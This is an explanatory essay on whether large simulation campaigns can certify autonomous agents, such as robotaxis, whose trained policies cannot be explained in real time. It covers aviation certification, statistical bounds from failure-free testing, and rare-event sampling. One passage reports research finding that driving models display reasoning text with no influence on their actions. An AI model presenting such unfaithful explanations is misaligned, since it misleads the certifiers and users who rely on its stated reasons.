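# Whether large-scale simulation can certify autonomous agents whose decisions cannot be explained in real time

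## Certification, simulation and decisions that come too fast to explain

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or under its rules, that a system meets stated safety requirements. Airliners, trains, cars and pacemakers all need some version of it before the public may use them. Autonomous agents are newer candidates for certification. They choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that pick their own route, and programs that operate other software for a user. An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but increasingly they train neural networks to serve as policies. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and a training program adjusts those numbers on examples or practice runs until the outputs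 are good enough.

Nobody can tell from those numbers why the agent did what it did, especially while it is acting. One response is to measure the agent's behaviour instead of explaining it. A developer runs a simulation campaign, a planned set of simulated runs whose results serve as evidence, and gives the authority a bound on how often the agent fails. Simulation is cheap compared with road or flight testing, hurts nobody, and can repeat the same near-collision a million times with small changes. Regulators already give it some weight. The UN vehicle rules of June 2026 call for simulation alongside track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It is harder to say whether simulation alone, or nearly alone, could justify certifying an agent whose decisions nobody can explain.

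A driverless taxi is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour past a row of parked vans when something low and pale moves out between two of them. It could be a child or a plastic bag. Braking hard could cause the car behind to hit the taxi, a needless risk if the object is a bag, but failing to brake could kill a child. The taxi must decide within half a second, in which it travels about seven metres and a person could read perhaps two words.

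### How engineers ordinarily certify software

Civil aviation has the most demanding certification process. Engineers first assess how bad the failure of each aircraft function would be, and the worse the consequence, the rarer the failure must be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for flight control as 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous operation. Nobody tests software for that long. Instead, the severity of a failure determines how strictly the developer must work under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which has five levels from A (the strictest) to E.

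Suppose engineers built the robotaxi's braking software this way. They would start from the requirement that the car must brake fully when an obstacle in its path is nearer than its stopping distance. Designers would split that into smaller requirements, one for measuring the distance to the obstacle, one for computing the stopping distance from speed and road surface, and one for the brake command. A programmer would then write the code, including a line that compares the two distances. Testers would place obstacles just inside and just outside the threshold and record the results. A reviewer could trace each requirement forward to the code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. Tracing backward matters just as much as tracing forward because, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), it ensures that every line is there for a reason.

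Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A line that no requirement-based test reaches may do something nobody asked for, or the requirements may be incomplete.

This process also produces explanations as a by-product. If the taxi with hand-written code brakes, an engineer can trace the braking to the comparison that triggered it, the requirement behind that comparison and the hazard behind that requirement. Certifiers never had to demand reasons separately because the paperwork already contained them.

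Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been due to a failure of software certified under the standard. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, separates verification (did we build the thing right?) from validation (did we build the right thing?). The traced chain is much better at verification than at validation.

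### Where a trained policy breaks the chain

If a trained network replaces the hand-written braking software, the top-level requirement and the tests remain, but the traceable steps between them disappear. The network's source code is a fairly short program for multiplying and adding numbers, and much the same program could sort photographs. The taxi brakes for a child because of the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and no weight or group of weights corresponds to "nearer than the stopping distance" as the programmer's line did. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, writing from inside the aircraft industry, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that reviewers cannot draw direct links from requirement to implementation because people cannot interpret the weights.

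Coverage also fails, because one test case can achieve 100 per cent when every input exercises every neuron to some degree. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an experiment in which a single randomly picked input did so. The developer can still meet the formal target, but meeting it no longer exposes unintended functions, as it was meant to.

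The requirements also become less clear. Dstl observes that training data partly express what the developer wants. For example, the developer conveys "slow down when approaching an obstacle" to the network through many examples of cars slowing down. No engineer wrote a requirement about a pale shape between two vans, and the examples may or may not cover it.

Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But the general problem is NP-complete, so the time that every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Proof also requires access to the weights, which makers of commercial systems rarely share. Aviation's standards bodies have been working on other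 guidance for trained components since 2019. Their document, ED-324, is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the EUROCAE web page for the committee writing it.

### Who makes the finding, and on what argument

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, define certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, and add that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. Type approval, the usual arrangement for cars in Europe, fits this definition closely. After an independent body has tested examples of a type of vehicle, an authority confirms that production samples will meet specified performance standards. The maker must also show that later vehicles will match the ones tested. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type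 Approval?* calls this conformity of production, and the agency will not issue an approval without it.

In the United States, by contrast, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies with the federal safety standards, and the law requires it to exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. This self-certification hardly meets Fisher and colleagues' definition of certification, since no independent body makes the finding. It does meet the broader definition, because the manufacturer acts under the authority's rules and faces penalties for breaking them.

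A safety case is an argument rather than a procedure, and it can support an authority's approval or a maker's declaration. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to industrial disasters, including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, and says that requiring explicit safety arguments was meant to help prevent others like them.

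A safety case is attractive for a trained policy because the robotaxi's maker can choose what evidence to offer. A neural network cannot satisfy a checklist that demands traceable code. With a safety case, the maker can offer simulated runs, but must also argue why those runs support the claim that the taxi is safe in its operational design domain, the stated places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it may operate. A million runs can look impressive even if they don't bear on that claim, which can make a weak argument harder to notice.

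### Three meanings of "cannot be explained in real time"

People use "cannot be explained in real time" for three different situations. In the worst, no faithful explanation exists that a person could follow. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the computation behind an output, from those that merely seem plausible to a human reader.

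Some recent driving models write out their reasoning in words as they plan a path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) swapped in contradictory rationales for the same scene, one calling for emergency braking, others for a turn or hard acceleration. The planned path hardly changed as long as the model had its camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on AlpaMayo-1.5 in any configuration, and it had a small influence on OpenREAD only when the images were removed. The paper calls the text "functionally decorative". A robotaxi using such a model could display "child ahead, braking" and brake, even though the text had no effect on the braking. The experiment shows that the explanations these models write are not faithful accounts of their decisions, but it does not rule out that a faithful account could be produced another way.

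Sometimes a faithful explanation exists but takes longer than the decision. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) works with rule-based planners that leave a trace of the active constraints, candidate paths, safety checks and scores. An engineer could follow such a trace given enough time, but not in half a second. Producing the reasoning can also take the machine too long. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls verbose language reasoning "too slow for real-time driving", which is why some developers move the reasoning out of words and into the network's internal numbers. This may leave no readable explanation at all, and the survey asks how anyone could then verify that the faster model has kept what made the original reasoning useful.

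In other cases investigators can only reconstruct an explanation afterwards. They might replay the taxi's recorded sensor data through the same network, delete the pale shape, then the shadow under the van, and see which deletion stops the braking. Such experiments can reveal a good deal, but they leave room for rationalization, a coherent story with no causal link to the decision. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* calls the difference between a model's stated rationale and what determined its motion the "faithfulness gap". It proposes to close this gap by training on reasons taken from the planner that chose the path, instead of on reasons written afterwards.

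All three predicaments produce an opaque decision, one for which no faithful explanation that a person can follow is available when the agent makes it. But they affect different people. A remote supervisor who might override the taxi needs the reason within the half-second, while a certifier works months ahead and can use a slow explanation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency draws a similar line between development explainability for engineers and auditors and operational explainability for users such as pilots. The certifier's main difficulty arises when no faithful explanation exists, however much time is available.

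An older classification, published by the sociologist Jenna Burrell in 2016, sorts opacity by its cause. The three causes are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical literacy among observers, and the scale and complexity of machine learning, which does not match the way people reason. If the robotaxi's maker gives the authority its code, weights and training data, and the authority hires good engineers to study them, the first two causes are removed. Scale and complexity remain, and they are the main reason a faithful explanation may be missing altogether. Burrell's classification does not cover time. A published, hand-written planner that any engineer can read is not opaque in any of these three ways, but it still makes decisions on the road faster than a person can follow them.

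Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, extends the scheme to behaviour that emerges from interactions in open, physical environments. The taxi and the cyclist beside it react to each other, so even a perfect understanding of the taxi's weights would not be enough to predict what they will do. This is a point in favour of simulation, which runs the agent and its surroundings together.

### The argument for certifying by simulation

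Levy and Perl offer a recent and unusually explicit version of certification by behaviour. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A statistical test then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to its internals. For a given input, such as a camera image, the test generates many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each one. If those scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tail of the curve gives the probability that a random alteration makes the network err.

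The estimates came within 1 per cent of the true probabilities on collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count. They took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. Levy and Perl concede that the scores do not always follow a bell curve. They demonstrate the procedure, which they present as aviation's approach carried over to AI, on an autonomous braking system. The comparison is only partly right, because aviation sets numerical limits for functions but accepts software on the strength of the traced chain, without measuring its failure rate.

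Altered images are not whole drives, but a simulation campaign applies the same reasoning to drives. Let *p* be the chance that a run in the simulator ends in a defined failure, and *q* the chance that the corresponding stretch of real driving does. The campaign yields information about *p*. The certificate has to be about *q*. Four premises connect them:

1. Enough runs, or a good enough search for failures, put a bound on *p*.
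2. The simulated situations match those the agent will meet.
3. The simulator predicts how the agent really behaves in those situations.
4. The agent and its surroundings stay as they were during the tests.

Therefore, the argument concludes, an authority may certify the agent without an explanation of its decisions.

For the robotaxi, the first premise is that the taxi hit a child less often than the authority's limit across a very large number of simulated encounters with a shape between vans. The situations match only if the campaign's mix of children, bags, rain and low sun resembles the city's. The simulator is predictive if its rendered child and wet asphalt lead to the same braking and stopping distance as real ones. Stability fails if the maker replaces the network in an overnight update, or if pedestrians learn that robotaxis always yield and start stepping out more freely.

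More runs improve only the bound on *p*. If the simulated rain is wrong, ten times as many runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The conclusion also assumes that a low failure rate is enough for certification. Fisher and colleagues would dispute this, since they hold that certifiers must sometimes know why a system acted as well as what it did. That dispute matters most if the premises hold, and the following sections test them in order.

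## How much a run of successful tests can prove

Suppose the robotaxi passes the parked vans 1,000 times in a simulator, a child steps out every time, and the taxi never hits the child. Its failure probability *p* could still be well above zero. A taxi that fails once in 10,000 encounters would pass all 1,000 tests about 90 per cent of the time, so the clean record is hardly evidence against that failure rate. A taxi that fails once in 100 would almost never pass them all.

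### The bound from a clean record

If the runs are independent, an agent with failure probability *p* completes *n* of them without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.00299, or one failure in about 334 encounters. The 95 per cent means that an agent worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this taxi has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the limit. That chance also depends on how good the taxi was likely to be before anyone tested it.

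With one failure in *n* runs, the limit is the *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures or one is 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so *p* is about 4.74/*n*.

A single failure therefore raises the limit by 58 per cent, and a maker who wants to keep the original claim needs 58 per cent more runs. The maker must decide before testing how many failures to allow. If it plans for a clean record and adds the extra runs only after seeing one failure, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the claimed limit can pass either with no failures in the original runs or with one failure followed by none in the extra runs. Its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, so the maker can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

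### From runs to miles and hours

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

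Cars safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Cars twice as safe would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance.

It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people, because the test has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, 5 billion miles, or 225 years with the same fleet, would give an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years. The figure for a 5 per cent improvement, which they call "almost ludicrous", is 215 billion miles.

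One reply is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so the crash rate may be the better measure. From RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's table gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. Either distance is feasible, but inferring the death rate from the crash rate assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as severe as a human driver's. An agent that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at full speed would do well on Bishop's measure.

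Showing that a flight control system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is much harder, because it takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The table gives both cases, with a column for 1,000 simulators running ten times faster than real time. In that column, the simulated cars average 25 miles an hour.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failures seen | Exposure needed | Real-world time | Time on the simulators |
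|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 0 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years (100 cars) | 46 days |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 1 | 435 million miles | 20 years (100 cars) | 73 days |
| At most one failure per billion hours | 0 | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years (one system) | 34 years |
| At most one failure per billion hours | 1 | 4.7 billion hours | 541,000 years (one system) | 54 years |

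Simulation makes it possible to meet the road target within an ordinary development schedule. Meeting the aviation target in a year would take about 34,000 such simulators, which would be expensive but no longer absurd.

### Why testing looked hopeless in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 persuaded many safety engineers that testing could not show that a system met such targets. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this and found none that worked.

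The most natural way to estimate reliability from testing is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one reanalysed experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the reliability target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years of running, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

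Redundancy can make failures rarer, but it helps less when the systems tend to fail together. If two braking systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, they both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail there too. Two networks trained on similar street footage could easily share a weakness for pale shapes in low sun.

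Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. An assessor who starts with no opinion and then watches a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure, so an even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. They add that strong prior beliefs could fill the gap, but a thousand-hour test adds so little evidence that anyone who then believes the system will run a million hours without failure must essentially have believed it before the test.

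Aviation's software standard judges software by its development process because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹. A trained policy is in a worse position because it lacks the traced chain from requirements to code, so the case for it has to rely on testing.

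Neither paper rules out testing for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. They proposed designing the surrounding plant or vehicle so that it does not need software more reliable than that.

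### Starting from evidence instead of ignorance

Assessors usually know something about an agent before testing begins. But Bayesian statistics normally requires them to express that knowledge as a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. If they choose a curve for convenience and the tests produce no failures to correct it, its shape may determine the result.

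Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state only a confidence θ that the car meets some strict engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real car's failure rate can fall. They then search every prior distribution consistent with those statements for the one least favourable to the car. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no worse than a required limit *b* is at least

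θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

The formula is based on the pessimistic assumption that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car only just misses the limit. Those two cars are the hardest to tell apart by driving them.

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as *b* and set a goal, ε, that is 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident in the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. Slightly more than doubling the odds takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none. The two methods agree when the starting confidence is about 50 per cent.

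In this last case, less testing is needed because of prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. They must show 90 per cent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven a mile on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple safety channel that stops the car when the network errs. The channel would contain no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional means. That is reasonable, but the confidence then comes from a component that people understand, and it is hard to see what would justify it for an opaque policy acting alone.

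A developer's track record might also raise θ. Littlewood and Strigini show that if *n* earlier products all met their target, someone who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting its own. Eight successes give 90 per cent. But the assessor would have to know that all eight met the target, which is as hard to establish for each of them as for the new product, and the ninth product would have to resemble them in the ways that matter. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier simulation can also raise θ, though an assessor who uses a set of runs to justify θ cannot count those runs again among the successful tests.

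The method also requires far more driving after even one death. Zhao and colleagues set the floor, the lowest death rate they consider possible, at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. One death in the record moves the good cars in the least favourable prior from just meeting the goal to this floor, where they are practically perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them. For someone who was 90 per cent confident beforehand that the car meets the goal, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, nearly four times the distance required by the ordinary one-failure bound. However many miles the car drives without a death, the stated beliefs never support a claim stricter than the goal ε.

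### What has to be true of the runs

All these calculations treat *n* as a count of independent trials, but simulated runs are often not independent. A maker might build 1,000 street scenes and generate a million runs by varying the child's starting point and coat colour. If the taxi handles either all the variants of a scene or none, the million runs contain only 1,000 independent results, and the limit is three in a thousand instead of three in a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessor does not need to assume independence. That may make the calculation valid, but near-identical runs still provide less information than independent ones.

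The runs must also come from the same fixed distribution that the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and that operating systems fail at very different rates at different sites. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a car needs when it moves to a new city. Suppose a car has 69 million clean miles in one city, which is enough for the claim there, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that a second city is no more dangerous for it. The car still needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city. At 80 per cent confidence it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The requirement can be higher in the second city because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the engineering goal in the first, but has only a comparison between the cities to rely on in the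 second.

The same figures apply to a new software version in the same city. A strict assessor restarts the count after every change because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. Developers who repair the agent during a campaign and report the total number of runs are adding up results from different agents. A later section discusses how far an update can inherit old evidence.

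A person or program also has to recognise each failure. If the checker detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with none recorded is 6/*n*, not 3/*n*. If it cannot detect a whole class of failures, the record provides no evidence about that class. For example, a collision detector will register a taxi hitting a child, but it may not register one that passes ten centimetres away at full speed and misses only because the child happened to stand still.

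More runs don't remove doubt about whether the checker can detect the relevant failures. Suppose an assessor initially thinks that the taxi is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the checker cannot detect these failures. Even an endless clean record can raise confidence in the taxi only to about 98 per cent. The assessor should also trust the checker less afterwards than before, because a checker that cannot detect the failures would also produce a clean record.

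### What cheap simulated runs change

Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time but dismissed it for flight control. They argued that real-time programs tend to use all the computing power available, and that judging whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, conceded that computers had since become fast and cheap enough for very extensive simulated testing. They thought other doubts would now limit what it could show, especially doubts about whether the test equipment and the checker can be fully trusted. They also denied ever proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others had often attributed one to them.

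Simulation also lets a maker skip the driving in which nothing happens. Suppose a child steps out between vans once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the authority will tolerate one such collision in a billion hours. The taxi can then fail in at most one encounter in a million, and 3 million clean runs would support that. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 fast simulators would finish these runs in under two hours, but they would need 34 years to simulate all the driving in between as well. Importance sampling, covered in the next section, can reduce the number of runs further.

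The reduction in testing depends on knowing, from evidence other than the runs, that such encounters happen once in 1,000 hours and not once in 100. The result also covers only this type of encounter. The 3 million runs provide no evidence about whether the taxi would make a fatal mistake around, for example, a fallen power line that nobody thought to simulate.

Running more simulations increases the number of tests, *n*, but it doesn't make near-copies independent, improve the checker or narrow the gap between simulator and road. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation. If the simulated miles had been free of fatal crashes, independent, realistic and all driven by one version of the software, they would have put the death rate at least 36 times below the human one. A developer's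 running total doesn't meet these conditions, because the developer uses the simulator to find failures and keeps changing the software in response.

### What a large fleet has shown on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Its city-by-city figures add up to 220.6 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet covered about 51 million in three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months instead of 12.5 years.

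Across five cities, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, regardless of fault. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000. That is enough events to estimate a rate to within about 15 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the figures to the end of March imply three where the benchmark predicts 50. The 95 per cent upper limit for three observed events is 7.75, and even at that limit the rate would be 84 per cent below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

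Deaths are still too rare to prove much. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorcycles and country roads. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation that analysts raised in a report by Quartz (2026). A single policy probably did not drive all those miles, since developers usually update their cars over time.

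For injury crashes, though, this is much stronger evidence than any simulation alone could offer, because the children, rain and wet asphalt were real. Waymo could collect it only after the authorities had let its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

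## Searching for rare failures instead of waiting for them

A simulator that samples encounters as often as they happen on the road spends nearly all its time on ones the robotaxi handles well. If the taxi fails once in a million encounters, the developer must simulate a million, on average, to see one failure. Developers can instead search for failures by adding glare, wetting the road or delaying the child's appearance until the taxi fails. They have several good ways of doing this, but most of them do not estimate how often those failures would happen on the road.

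### Why finding failures does not bound them

Falsification means searching for any run in which the agent fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes falsification from estimating the failure probability, which it describes as important for acceptance and certification.

Suppose a falsifier finds that the taxi hits a child in a grey coat who steps out 14 metres ahead, in low sun, on a wet road. The developer now knows that *p* is above zero and has a specific failure to fix, but cannot tell from this result whether such a collision happens once in a thousand encounters or once in ten billion.

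A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate either. The 3/*n* limit does not apply, because a falsifier chooses each run based on earlier ones. If it spends 100,000 runs on heavy rain because the first near miss happened in rain, those runs don't show how the agent behaves in sunshine. Corso and colleagues write that developers may consider a system safe once they have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure. For an agent with millions of possible inputs, "adequately" is hard to define.

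### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous runs more often than they occur, and then corrects for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in the stated distribution. The developer chooses a second distribution *g*, called the proposal, in which dangerous scenarios are more common, draws *n* scenarios from it and runs them all. A safe run counts as zero. A failed run counts as its weight, *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The estimate is the average:

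*p̂* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

For example, suppose the sun is low in one encounter in 100 and the developer raises this to one in two. A collision in low sun then counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth of a collision. A collision in ordinary light counts as 0.99/0.5, or nearly two, because the developer now samples such encounters about half as often as they occur. If every scenario in which the taxi fails has some chance of being sampled, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average approaches *p* as the campaign is repeated.

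The savings can be enormous. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*np*), so measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs. For importance sampling, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*].

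Here *r* is the share of runs that fail under the proposal, and *D* measures how much the weights of those failures vary, with zero meaning they are all equal. If 10 per cent of runs fail and their weights are nearly constant, the bracket comes to 9, so 900 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error. About 90 of them fail, each with a weight of one in 100,000, so averaging over all 900 runs gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. At 20 seconds a run, a single real-time simulator would need five hours for these 900 runs and 63 years for the 100 million plain runs.

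### The failure region that the proposal misses

Suppose the taxi also fails to recognise children carrying large boxes, and this failure is nine times as probable as the one in low sun. The true failure probability is then ten in a million. The developer doesn't know about the boxes, and the proposal concentrates on low sun, so it produces a child carrying a large box only once in a million runs.

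A campaign of 900 runs has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no such child. The developer then reports a failure probability of one in a million, give or take 10 per cent, which is ten times too low. Nothing in the results reveals the error, because the error bar is calculated from the weights of the failures that occurred, and those weights are nearly equal. In the rare campaign that includes a child with a box, the collision has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to one in 100, a thousand times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but an authority that sees only one campaign will almost certainly see an underestimate.

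Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives some failures too little probability compared with how often they occur. In the example, the true value of *D* is about 81,000, and reaching a 10 per cent error would take 81 million runs, compared with only 10 million for plain sampling. The developer cannot discover this by computing *D* from the 900 runs, because those runs are missing the failures that make *D* large.

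*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) considers a very simple system that fails when a normally distributed variable is far above or far below zero. It proves that if the proposal distribution centres on the upper failures, the estimate settles near the probability of those failures alone, and its apparent error stays small. With failure limits at 4 and −3.6 standard deviations, the estimate would be about a sixth of the true probability. Something similar can happen with driving software. In one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a standard method for fitting proposals noticeably under-sampled failures in two regions and over-sampled a rarer kind between them.

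Under-coverage is worst for opaque policies. As Arief and colleagues explain, an efficient proposal has to cover the most likely failure in every separate failure region, and finding these failures usually requires knowledge of how the system works. An engineer can identify many of them for the hand-written braking rule and include them in the proposal. The rule will fail if the car overestimates the distance to an obstacle, underestimates its own speed or assumes too much grip. Nobody can derive such a list from a network's weights, so the developer knows only the failure regions that someone has already thought of or that a search has found. Trusting the result of importance sampling therefore requires at least a fairly complete account of how the policy fails, although the method was supposed to work without an explanation of the policy.

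### Methods that work their way towards failure

Subset simulation splits one tiny probability into several larger ones, so the developer doesn't have to choose a proposal. The developer scores each run by how near it came to failure, perhaps by the closest distance between taxi and child, and sets a series of thresholds. Suppose one run in ten comes within two metres, one in ten of those comes within a metre, and so on until contact at the sixth threshold. The failure probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and about a thousand runs at each level give a fair estimate of each factor. To produce runs for the next level, the program takes one that has passed the latest threshold and changes it slightly, for instance by having the child set off a little later. It discards the change if the new run no longer passes.

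*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports that this method greatly outperforms plain sampling on a linear test problem, where the system moves steadily towards failure in one direction. But the score must change as any kind of failure approaches. If the taxi keeps a normal distance from children until one carries a box, the early thresholds will select runs with low sun, and the later runs will be variations on those. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) constructs counterexamples to the method, and Arief and colleagues warn that it too can underestimate the probability of failure without any sign of trouble.

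Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the first one fail. At every time step, this stress-testing agent chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the taxi's estimate of the child's position. Its reward for the step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less probable disturbances earn less. It also receives a penalty if the run ends without a collision, often one that grows with the distance by which the taxi missed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a collision earns the highest total reward. Finding that sequence is useful, but once the agent has found one good way to cause collisions, the reward does little to encourage a search for others.

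*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) aims to find a variety of failures by generating disturbances with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model first learns from ordinary disturbances. In each round it generates 10,000 new ones, and the simulator measures how close each brings the system to failure. The program then tightens its threshold so that only the most dangerous 30 or 50 per cent of the new batch meet it, and retrains the model on the dangerous examples collected so far. The rounds continue until the threshold reaches actual failure.

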